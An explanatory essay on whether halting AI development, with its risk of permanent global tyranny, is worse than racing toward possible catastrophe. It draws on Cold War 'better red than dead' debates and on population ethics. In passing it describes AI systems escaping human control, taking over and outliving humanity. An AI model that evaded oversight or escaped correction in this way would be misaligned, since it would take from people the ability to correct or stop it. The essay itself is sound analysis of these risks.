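# Weighing the risk of permanent world tyranny against the risk of catastrophe in deciding how fast to develop AI

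## The choice and its Cold War precedent

Governments and AI companies can slow the development of more capable AI or let it go as fast as competition drives it. Fast development could lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. A slowdown strict enough to rule that out might require worldwide control over computing, and whoever held that control might never give it up. The result could be a stable global tyranny, meaning repressive rule over the whole world that can last for centuries or longer because nothing inside or outside it can remove it. A policy's merits also depend on how likely it is to avoid both catastrophe and tyranny.

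Both policies come in degrees, and their dangers are easiest to see at the extremes. In a race, companies or states compete to develop AI at or near the greatest possible speed. A halt is an enforced stop to building more capable AI, lasting for years or indefinitely. Its enforcers would mainly control compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run advanced AI. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that chips come from a narrow supply chain, whereas research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with any chips that escape the controls, so a long halt would probably have to become stricter over time.

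People most often associate an AI race with loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own aims and people can no longer correct or stop them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three other dangers alongside it: misuse of AI by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and lock-in. Lock-in means that values or institutions become very hard to change, permanently. A stable global tyranny is one form of it, though a world could also lock in bad values without a dictator.

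Tyrannies have so far been temporary. *Stable totalitarianism: an overview*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, begins with the Khmer Rouge, which murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population but ruled for only four years. Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). Internal resistance or war tended to bring them down, or the dictator died and the successors changed course. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear, and AI might help it manage internal resistance and succession. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a regime an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that Ord classes it as an existential risk, although humanity would survive, because people would lose the better futures still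 open to them. A world dictatorship that fell after thirty years would be horrific but would not count as a stable global tyranny. 80,000 Hours does not think a stable global tyranny is the most likely outcome.

### Deterrence and disarmament

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By then the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, had failed. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within three years. One such weapon could obliterate a city the size of Moscow or New York. Fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 killed a Japanese fisherman, Aikichi Kuboyama, several months later. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell cited the Bikini deaths in the manifesto he issued with Albert Einstein and other scientists.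 The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* describes how the manifesto warned first of the loss of great cities, then that radiation from an all-out war could leave a dead planet.

Western governments relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence became mutual once each superpower could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. Critics proposed unilateral disarmament, or giving up one's own nuclear weapons whatever the rival does. In Britain, the writer J.B. Priestley argued for it in a *New Statesman* article that prompted the founding of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, as McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* recounts. Russell helped to found the campaign, and wrote in 1958 that communist domination was a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only alternatives left.

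The slogan "better red than dead" expressed that judgement. Its reverse, "better dead than red", expressed unconditional opposition to communism. The Oxford English Dictionary, cited in Word Histories' *'better red than dead'* (2018), finds no evidence that a German version from the Nazi period came before the reverse slogan, though people often trace it to one. Hannah Arendt rejected both slogans. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site WIST, she objected that risking one's own life for freedom is very different from risking the human species for it. Of "better red than dead", she wrote that an old truth that has ceased to apply "does not become any truer by being stood on its head."

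The slogans also misdescribed the decision as a choice between war and Soviet rule, when each available policy changed the chances of both. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued for disarmament on that basis in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). He granted that deterrence was very likely to prevent Soviet domination, but saw a significant chance that it would lead to nuclear war, perhaps within thirty years. Missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles gave both governments a reason to strike first. Each feared a technical breakthrough by the other and so kept developing new and less stable weapons. False alarms were frequent. Other countries followed the superpowers' example and armed themselves, and the constant threat of annihilation sustained the fear and hatred that make war likely.

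McMahan thought American disarmament would remove or weaken most of these causes. The Soviet Union would have no American missiles to pre-empt, and an accidental Soviet launch would bring no retaliation. The United States would still have conventional forces and perhaps a territorial militia, but it would lose its protection against nuclear blackmail, in which Soviet leaders use or threaten a few nuclear strikes to force a surrender. McMahan conceded that this danger might grow significantly but gave reasons to think it limited: blackmail would provoke the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into building their own arsenals, and even a successful blackmailer would have to govern a large and hostile population. Disarmament would therefore not raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war. Since McMahan thought war far worse, that was enough to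 prefer disarmament to deterrence as the superpowers then practised it. But a small arsenal that deterred only nuclear attack might have been better than either.

Much depends on that comparison of two changes in probability, and McMahan admitted that the rise in the risk of domination was speculative. The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked which policy had the better chance of avoiding both disasters, and favoured deterrence. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without a nuclear war and without having dominated the West, but this did not settle the dispute, because a single good outcome is compatible with either a small risk or a large one that did not materialise.

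### How far the parallel goes

| | Cold War | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that risks destruction | Deterrence: nuclear war | Race: catastrophe |
| Policy that risks tyranny | Unilateral disarmament: Soviet domination | Halt: stable global tyranny |
| Third outcome | Neither war nor domination | Neither catastrophe nor tyranny, with or without advanced AI |
| Feared tyrant | The rival | The rival, the enforcer of a halt, or the winner of the race |

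The main mismatch is in the last row. An American who feared tyranny in 1960 feared the Soviet Union, and nuclear weapons were the defence against it. With AI, either restraint or a race could lead to tyranny. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, Claude's developer, but writes in a personal capacity, favours building the means to restrain AI. Even so, his two central fears about using them are that many forms of international restraint concentrate power and that restraint could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Barnett and Scher describe a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. They count an authoritarian power grab among the ways it could fail.

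Barnett and Scher's ratings of these policies would remove the dilemma. They rate the risk of bad lock-in as high for the American project and middling for an internationally agreed halt, and the risk of losing control as high for the project and low for the halt. A halt would then be safer on both counts, which even McMahan did not claim about disarmament. If private companies race under light regulation, they rate lock-in as middling, the same as under a halt, and loss of control as high. These are the judgements of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt, and someone more afraid of whoever enforces the halt would rate its lock-in risk higher. In a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose argued that a successful ban on advanced AI would have to involve some level of global tyranny. Scott Alexander,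 who writes the blog, called worry about world dictatorship silly, arguing that global treaties fail because nobody signs them or because they do not work.

The word "halt" also covers two situations that people distinguished during the Cold War. If one country stops developing AI while its rivals continue, its position resembles unilateral disarmament, and the tyrant to fear is again the rival. A worldwide halt is closer to the international control that the Baruch Plan proposed. It would address the threat from rivals by binding every country, but it would also create an enforcer that could itself become a tyrant.

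The choice is a practical one in late 2026 because people with power over AI have begun to call for a slowdown. In September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects to entrusting so much power to Amodei and asks whether the industry should police itself. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed three bills that would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator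 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban. Before any of these proposals, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that safety rules restricting access to the strongest models could leave a few groups more powerful than any state. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, likewise fears people who use AI to oppress others more than he fears extinction.

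### Weighing the outcomes

The standard way to compare risky policies is by expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. By this method, someone who thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad as stable global tyranny should accept up to ten extra percentage points of tyranny risk to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one point, if nothing else changes. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should accept at most one extra point. But the choice of policy also affects the value of the third outcome, in which neither happens, because a race that ended well would bring new medicines and wealth sooner than a halt would.

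The method requires numbers for how likely and how bad each outcome is, and reliable ones may not exist, a situation called deep uncertainty. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Franzen reports in an article arguing that such fears are overdone. An insurer can count past house fires, but there are no records of past AI takeovers or permanent world tyrannies to count, so a figure like Hubinger's expresses an informed person's degree of belief. Under deep uncertainty, people may still be able to judge that one outcome is worse or more likely than another, without knowing by how much.

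An outcome is irreversible if nothing anyone does later can restore what it destroyed. Extinction is the clearest case, and a stable global tyranny comes close by definition. Even a correctable mistake does harm until people correct it, but an irreversible one also takes away every later chance to do better. Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, is therefore important.

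One argument for a halt is that it keeps options open, since governments can lift it later but may be unable to withdraw an AI system that has escaped their control. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting AI development for an extremely long time is low, and compares the worry to a burning person refusing to let anyone put out the fire for fear of never getting warm again. Matthew Barnett was less sure in the 2023 debate, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Even a very long halt leaves later generations free to change their minds, but only if the people enforcing it still answer to someone.

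## Which is worse, domination or destruction

Cold War writers who ranked nuclear war against Soviet rule disagreed about how many people the war would kill, how people would live under a conqueror, and whose interests counted. Bertrand Russell preferred atomic war to one kind of world tyranny in 1945, but by 1959 he was questioning anyone's right to make such a choice for others.

### Russell and the hydrogen bomb

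In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Russell wrote in an article that he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) links the article to reports of Soviet plunder in eastern Germany and expulsions in Poland. Russell wanted to make the Soviet Union join a new confederation of nations, by war if it refused. Over the next three years he developed the argument that if the Soviet Union built its own atomic bombs, a war in which both sides used them was likely at some point, and that a small war soon, with bombs on only one side, would do less harm than an immense one later.

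The war Russell was willing to accept in 1945 would have killed a great many people, but it could not have ended humanity. According to Lackey, the United States had two atomic bombs that year and no more than fifty in 1948. Russell told the House of Lords in November 1945 that nuclear war would destroy civilisation, in a speech that also predicted cheaper bombs and, eventually, a fusion bomb. Even so, he was weighing tyranny against a war that many people would have survived.

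The hydrogen bomb greatly increased the number of people a war could kill. Russell explained in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) that an atomic bomb could destroy a city but could not exterminate a scattered rural population, whereas a hydrogen bomb was roughly a thousand times as powerful and spread radioactive dust far beyond its target. He cited a 1958 American estimate that a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everyone in Britain and Western Europe. In 1956 General James Gavin, who ran the US Army's research and development, had told a Senate subcommittee that an American attack on the Soviet Union would kill several hundred million people. Depending on the wind, most of them would be Soviet citizens or the deaths would reach well into Western Europe.

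These numbers still fall short of extinction, and Russell noted that fallout tended not to cross the equator. He listed three possible results of a war: the end of the species, a few bands of plunderers, or at best harsh governments rationing the necessities of life. By 1961 he could not imagine a nuclear war that left anyone free, although in 1945 he could still imagine an atomic war that prevented a world tyranny while doing terrible harm.

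In a passage of *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) that the Harvard Crimson reprinted, Bertrand Russell discussed people who thought "No World" better than a Communist one, or better than a capitalist one. He admitted that this view was hard to refute by abstract argument, but doubted that its holders had a right to impose it on everyone else by "the infliction of the death penalty". In an extract from his autobiography on the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he recalls his horror when Eleanor Roosevelt said during a BBC discussion that she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to Communism.

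Anti-communists liked to quote the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who had demanded liberty or death. Russell replied that Henry's death might have promoted liberty for other Americans, but that if everyone died, no one would be left to enjoy it. He also saw no justice in killing people in India and Africa, who were neutral in the conflict, so that a Western or Communist state could keep its form of government. And he thought a tyranny need not be permanent, since later generations might reform or overthrow it.

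Russell's rankings of 1945 and 1959 are compatible. Someone can prefer a limited atomic war to Nazi rule and also prefer Communist rule to extinction, because the two comparisons involve different wars and different tyrants. The Harvard Crimson points out that he had made a similar distinction before, opposing the First World War because he thought defeat by the Kaiser a lesser evil than war, and supporting the Second because he thought defeat by Hitler a greater one. Neither ranking covers the choice between extinction and a permanent Nazi-like world government, which is much closer to the comparison that AI raises.

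### Hook, Arendt and Jaspers

The American philosopher Sidney Hook had debated Russell in the magazine *The New Leader*, and he returned to the subject in *Partisan Review*'s symposium *The Cold War and the West* (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962). Hook saw the Cold War as a struggle over the freedom to choose one's own way of life and to say "no" to tyranny, a freedom people had often made great sacrifices to defend. He added that submission can lead to as many deaths as resistance, citing the murder of six million Jews, most of whom had no real chance to resist. The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) quotes him as saying that being a live jackal is better than being a dead lion "for jackals, not men".

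Hook also argued that if fear of a nuclear holocaust justified surrender, people who had died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to die resisting evils that their successors found tolerable. The obvious reply is that they expected other people to live on in freedom. Hook answered that they would have had no reason to fight if they had known the survivors would later give in. That is a fair complaint against giving in too easily. But it also implies that much of the point of resistance comes from the people who live on afterwards, and there would be none after a war that killed everyone.

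Some of Hook's opponents argued that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody survives. He called this a monstrous doctrine, because passengers on a sinking ship still have duties to one another even when all are about to drown. He was right, but Russell's question was closer to whether the captain may sink the ship to keep it from pirates, and the passengers' duties do not settle that.

Some people defended concessions by saying that the West was not very free, or that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin. Hook replied that if they thought nuclear war was the greatest evil, neither fact should matter to them, since they would not have resisted Stalin either. His objection works when the choice is between certain war and certain surrender, but it fails against someone comparing risks, because a milder conqueror makes a larger chance of conquest acceptable to them.

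His main reply was to reject the choice. He thought it sheer dogmatism to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life, and he was convinced that no such war would happen if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He added that surrender might not even bring safety, because the Chinese Communists, once they had nuclear weapons, might be less peaceful towards Moscow than the West had been, and the Western world could end up "both Red and Dead". The Soviet Union and China fought over their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but neither used nuclear weapons.

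Hannah Arendt, who wrote for the same symposium, suspected that people on both sides were avoiding the comparison they claimed to be making. She thought those who said "better dead than red" privately expected civilisation to survive. In the rest of the passage, as reproduced by WIST, she says those who said "better red than dead" privately expected that freedom would not vanish from the earth forever. Hook fits the first description, since he disputed that a war would kill everyone. Russell fits the second, as does the British disarmament campaign. *Quick and the Dead*, an article of the period, summed up the campaign's case as a willingness to risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union. So the best-known participants were not comparing extinction with permanent tyranny, because each side assumed a milder form of the outcome it said it preferred.

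Arendt also traced the older slogan to antiquity, when people believed that slaves were not human and that anyone who lost their freedom lost their human nature. She doubted that any of her contemporaries believed this. Her former teacher, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, held a view close to it. He had lived through the Nazi period in Germany, and shortly after the war he considered what would happen if dictatorship took over the English-speaking countries from within. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* that appears in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he wrote that there would then "no longer be an outside, nor a liberation", and that despotism would return with modern technology at its disposal. He added that nobody can enslave man forever, but he thought this a very distant comfort.

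Jaspers compared the two dangers in *The Future of Mankind*, which he published in German in 1958. He saw the bomb as a threat to life itself and total rule as a threat to a life worth living. Because he did not treat survival as the highest good, he rejected the view that avoiding extinction must come before everything else. Andren, writing in the journal *Existenz*, reports that Jaspers nonetheless thought the extermination of humanity likely and sought to prevent it through treaties and shared institutions that would limit the sovereignty of states.

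Jaspers used "a life worth living" to mean a free and dignified life, of the kind that total rule makes impossible. Later philosophers use the phrase more narrowly, for a life that is better for the person living it than no life at all. A political prisoner who loves her children and reads at night may still have a life worth living in this narrower sense, even if she has lost the life Jaspers meant. Jaspers's ranking is most persuasive with his own meaning, but a claim that people would be better off dead requires the narrower one.

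### McMahan's reply

Jeff McMahan used the narrower meaning when he defended the opposite ranking. He first objected to how people framed the question. Someone who says "better dead than red" may mean only that they would not find life under Soviet rule worth living, and McMahan thought such a preference absurdly narrow as a basis for policy. Asking what would be best for one's own country is an improvement, but it still leaves out the enemy's population, neutral countries and everyone not yet born.

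McMahan argued that a nuclear war would probably kill most people in the United States and its allies. He thought most of them would have found life under Soviet domination worth living, because most people who already lived under it did. For them, war would be the worse outcome.

Some people might sincerely prefer death to Soviet rule, but McMahan pointed out that they could still choose to die under it, whereas a nuclear war would also kill everyone who wanted to live. People invoke liberty to defend preferring nuclear war to submission, but that preference respects liberty less, because it overrides the wishes of everyone who would rather submit.

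McMahan pointed out that people who might prefer life among the ruins of a nuclear war to life under the Soviets had no guarantee of surviving the war. Even if they did survive, they would probably not be free. He cited the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged after a nuclear war to be authoritarian, so that the old differences between West and East would seem almost insignificant.

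In a nuclear war, people in neutral countries would face death, or at least fallout, cancer and political upheaval. For many of them, Soviet domination might be no worse than the lives they already had. McMahan supported this by asking whether one would rather be a dissident in Communist Poland or in Iran under the US-backed Shah. Comparing two repressive governments is a reasonable way to predict how a Soviet empire would have treated distant countries, but it gives little guidance about worse tyrannies.

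A remaining objection is that a person who would risk death to defend their country should, it seems, also support a policy that risks nuclear destruction. McMahan replied that people may accept the risk to themselves on the understanding that others will live on if they fail. A collective risk removes that assurance and also endangers future generations. Arendt's objection to "better dead than red" rested on the same distinction between individual and collective risk.

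### Future generations and the non-identity problem

McMahan argued mainly that it is extremely important for future generations to exist. When he wrote the essay in 1983, most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, but he argued that it would still greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives. He added in a later note that the theory of nuclear winter had made extinction look much more likely.

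The opposing argument seems simple. People who never exist cannot lose anything, so their interests give no reason to make sure that they exist. If they do exist, though, they have an interest in being free. Concern for future people would then be a reason to protect them from Soviet rule, but not a reason to avoid the risk that they never exist.

McMahan answered with an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, now known as the non-identity problem. Suppose the Soviet Union had taken over the United States in 1990, and a girl was born in Ohio in 2020 to parents who met while working at a state factory. Without the conquest, her parents would probably never have met. Even if they had, they would almost certainly have conceived a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Happier children might have been born in a free Ohio, but she would not have been one of them. So if her life is worth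 living, the conquest did not make her worse off.

The same reasoning applies to more people as time passes. Conquest would harm people who were already alive and some who would have been born anyway, but eventually everyone in the world would exist only because of it. Concern for these later people's interests therefore gives no reason to prevent Soviet rule, provided their lives are worth living. If their lack of freedom is still bad, it must be bad impersonally, meaning that the world is worse even though none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been. McMahan thought it was surely better, impersonally, for people to have worthwhile lives under Soviet domination than for nobody to exist.

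Someone could accept everything except that last step if they think injustice makes the world worse but the absence of people does not. McMahan therefore gave separate reasons to value the existence of future generations. Present lives would lose much of their meaning if no one came afterwards to continue people's projects or enjoy their work. The development of human culture may also have value apart from anyone's pleasure in knowing that it will continue.

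McMahan's most ambitious argument starts from the nearly universal view that it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life. He thought the best explanation was that this would harm the person created. If creating someone with a terrible life can harm them, then creating someone with a good life can benefit them. And if there is a moral reason to benefit people, there is a moral reason to create people who would have good lives.

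He considered several ways to resist this conclusion:

- One could deny that there is any reason to benefit people, as opposed to not harming them. But then it would be acceptable to let a great deal of happiness disappear, even when preventing the loss cost nothing.
- One could hold people responsible only for what they do, and not for what they fail to do. That would also excuse a failure to save someone from harm.
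- One could say that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, which leaves no one to complain about not being created. McMahan replied with a case from Parfit in which a policy slightly benefits people now but lowers the quality of life in the distant future. Because the policy also changes who is born, nobody is ever worse off for it, yet it seems plainly wrong.
- One could say that an act is wrong only if it violates a right. McMahan called this absurd.

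The argument still did not explain why extinction seems so bad. McMahan compared extinction with a decision not to settle a second planet, which might deprive just as many possible people of good lives. Almost everyone would consider extinction far worse. He concluded that the loss of meaning and the end of human culture explain the difference.

Valuing extra lives also leads towards Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. McMahan avoided it by suggesting that additional lives have some value, but that once the quality of life falls to a certain level, no number of them can make up for a further decline. His suggestion implies that a vast population leading drab but worthwhile lives under a dictator would be better than an empty world, but never better than a free world where people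 lived well.

Philosophers disagree about whether a good life can benefit someone who would otherwise not have existed. A reader who rejects that idea can still think extinction is worse than Soviet rule, because extinction would kill billions of people who want to live and end human culture. But the difference between the two would be smaller, and it would no longer grow with the number of possible future people.

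### When tyranny could be worse than extinction

The best-known accounts of existential risk include both outcomes, so they do not require a choice between them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such a risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His examples included a repressive totalitarian global regime. Ord likewise includes both extinction and an inescapable dystopia.

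Putting two outcomes in the same category does not make them equally bad. Suppose a good future has a total value of V, a permanent tyranny has a total value of T, and extinction has a value of zero because nobody is left to have good or bad experiences. Extinction then loses V, and tyranny loses V − T. If V is 1,000 and T is 10, tyranny loses 990, which makes it almost as bad as extinction. If T is 500, tyranny is half as bad. If T is −1,000, because misery outweighs everything good in people's lives, tyranny loses 2,000 and is twice as bad.

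This explains how people who agree about the facts can rank the outcomes differently. The two losses are nearly equal to someone who thinks mainly about the enormous future humanity could have, but very different to someone who thinks mainly about the people alive today, most of whom may go on living under tyranny and none of whom would survive extinction. By the same arithmetic, the loss from extinction is at most V, while the loss from tyranny can grow without limit as more people suffer under it for longer.

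Some researchers take that last possibility seriously. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable in severity and probability to the risk of extinction. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worried that dictators with sadistic or psychopathic traits might use advanced technology to make their rule permanent. If computer programs can suffer, a ruler with enough compute could also create far more victims than the number of people Earth could feed.

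Permanent repression does not by itself imply suffering on that scale. A dictator whose machines do all the work and policing has less reason to keep subjects healthy or content, but also no practical need to torment them. The worst cases require something more, such as a ruler who enjoys cruelty, an ideology of endless punishment, or a system that uses minds capable of suffering regardless of whether they suffer. Most permanent tyrannies would therefore plausibly be better than extinction, and a few would be much worse. If those few were bad enough, the average value across all of them could still be negative.

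McMahan's evidence does not rule out a tyranny under which life is not worth living. Most people who lived under Soviet domination thought their lives were worth living, and he inferred that they were right. But people may also stay alive because they fear death or because their children depend on them, and a regime with complete control of education could teach its victims to call themselves happy. More importantly, Soviet citizens had families, private jokes and some hope of change, and a future ruler might deprive people of all three.

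If lives under the tyranny are not worth living, several steps in McMahan's argument fail. He can still insist on counting everyone, but doing so now undermines his ranking, because each additional person and generation adds to the harm. His reason for refusing to risk everyone's life also weakens, because it depended on how much it matters that future people exist, and existence would no longer be good for them. Russell's complaint about consent remains, but it also applies to a policy that risks permanent tyranny, which imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

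The non-identity argument reverses for a child born into constant torment. The girl in Ohio had no complaint because her life, though unfree, was better than none, but this child's existence is itself bad for her, so she has a complaint whether or not she could have had a happier life. McMahan accepted that creating such a person is wrong, and he built his argument for creating happy people on that premise. Anyone who accepts the premise has a strong reason to prevent a permanent tyranny whose subjects are miserable, and the reason grows with their number.

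He points out that people can choose death under tyranny. Where this is true, it limits how bad tyranny can be for adults. But a government that watches everyone constantly might prevent suicide or punish the relatives of those who attempt it. Young children cannot make the choice, and a program running on someone else's computer may have no way to switch itself off. The tyrannies most likely to be worse than extinction are those in which escape through death is impossible, and his point does not apply to them.

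Under a real tyranny, some people would probably live well while others suffered terribly. Total welfare could then be positive even if millions of lives were unbearable. McMahan noted that people commonly think relieving misery is more important than promoting happiness. Anyone who gives suffering this extra weight will judge some of these mixed tyrannies worse than extinction, even when most of their inhabitants are glad to be alive.

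The value of zero for extinction also fits nuclear war better than AI. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no successors, but AI systems that escaped human control might survive and have experiences of their own. If those experiences were good, human extinction would lose less than V. If they were terrible, a world without people could contain as much suffering as the worst tyranny, so the risk of vast suffering would count against racing to develop AI as well as against halting.

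Finally, McMahan supported his preference for survival by remarking that Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever. Russell relied on the same hope when he wrote that improvement is possible while men continue to exist. A global tyranny that can never fall removes that hope, even if people's lives under it are worth living, so neither man's ranking fully applies to it.

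## Whether a world tyranny could be undone

The case for accepting Soviet rule rather than extinction relied partly on the forecast that Soviet rule would eventually end. McMahan offered little direct support beyond his point that the conquerors would have to govern a large and hostile American population. That is a good reason to expect trouble in the first years of an occupation, but a weaker reason to expect it fifty years later from people who had never lived under any other government.

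In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell describes using a similar hope against Hook, who by Russell's account thought Russian rule over the world would be worse than extinction. Russell gave the example of Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, who were only a generation apart, though he considered one horrible and the other admirable. He conceded that Hook could have cited many opposite cases, and that his appeal to hope "was not a logical argument". The example still shows how a tyranny can soften without a revolution or an invasion, since Genghis died and his descendants ruled differently. Subjects of a ruler who never died could not hope for a milder successor.

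Hook (1962) agreed that the Soviet regime was insecure at home. The regime jammed Western radio and shut its people in behind walls and barbed wire, which he took as a sign that it feared comparison with free countries. He added that its rulers doubted the loyalty of their own people and especially that of the nations they held captive.

But he thought resistance would be much harder once the West had surrendered. Resistance movements under Hitler could count on countries that were still free or at least hostile to Germany. Hook also expected a Communist dictatorship to organise an underground of its own to trap its opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that did not hand over its resistance fighters. Anyone who had favoured disarmament because they thought nothing was worth a nuclear war would then have the same reason to give the fighters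 up.

Such an ultimatum would work better against a few fighters hiding in a town the rulers could do without than against a general strike across a continent. Someone would also have to be willing to carry out the threat.

### What the Soviet collapse settles

In 1991 the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, a powerful secret police and no foreign army on its territory, yet it broke up. A nuclear-armed dictatorship can therefore end without losing a war. Such a state can crush its opponents in the way Hook explained only if its rulers are willing to use their weapons and still want to keep the system going.

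The collapse does not confirm McMahan's forecast, though, because he was predicting what would happen to a Soviet Union that had won. The real one always had richer rivals. An essay in The New York Review of Books says that when Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, came to power, he found that his country had lost a sixty-year competition with the West and needed drastic economic reform. A Soviet Union that ruled the world might have been just as poor, but it would have had no rival to lose to. Poverty alone had not brought such regimes down before. The Soviet state survived the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, and the Chinese state survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward.

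The essay also contrasts Gorbachev with China's leaders, who sent the army against student protesters in 1989 because they feared an independent workers' movement like Poland's Solidarity. East Germany's leaders held back from using military force that year. The essay attributes the difference between Gorbachev and the Chinese leaders mainly to their generation: he was born after the Russian Revolution, whereas China's elderly leaders had fought in their own country's revolution. If that is right, when a regime ends depends heavily on who happens to be in charge, so one collapse is weak evidence about how long another regime would last.

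### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

In his book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), excerpted on the economics website Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan tried to work out whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. He reasoned that if something inherent in totalitarianism makes it brief, it hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk, but that if luck ended the earlier regimes, a later one could learn from their mistakes.

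Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after twelve years. In the Soviet Union and China, the main turning point was a leader's death. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to introduce markets. In a later commentary on Econlib, Caplan argues that this pattern arises because revolutions favour bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, who are rare, so their successors are usually an improvement.

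Successors may also stop believing in the system. Caplan argued on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because it had let half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev take over. He thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have kept power by murdering a few million people, starting with active dissidents and eventually including anyone who had visited the West.

The successors lost their faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime needs loyal successors to last, and it could try to keep them loyal by isolating them from foreign influences, but then it would fall behind its rivals. Caplan regards this as the basic dilemma of totalitarian rule.

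Some evidence complicates this account. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian says he thinks struggles among China's leaders were mostly about managing one's relationship with the top leader, rather than about policy platforms. Deng's rise may therefore have had less to do with lost faith than Caplan suggests, although Mao still had to die first. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. But Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their kind of regime is the relevant one here. North Korea has also kept its system since 1948, through two successions and next to a far richer South Korea, so none of Caplan's causes is certain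 to end such a regime.

A world government would remove two of the causes. No foreign army could invade it, and its officials would have no freer country to envy. It would also escape Caplan's dilemma, because it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind other countries. New technology could then deal with succession by keeping a ruler alive or making successors more predictable. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one.

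Herb Kahler, a reader of his post, replied that a world government would also leave a would-be dictator without a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers. This is a fair point about how dictators gain power, but it is less reassuring about a regime that already has it, which can blame hidden traitors instead.

Caplan put the probability at 5 percent. As he explained on Econlib (2008), this was his estimate of the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise at some time in the next thousand years and then survive for at least another thousand. He also gave estimates that depend on what else happens, which 80,000 Hours reproduces:

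| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's estimate of the risk is 250 times as high with one country as with today's number of countries, so nearly all of his worry is about political unification. He warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could lead to it. But he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea, and that readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously.

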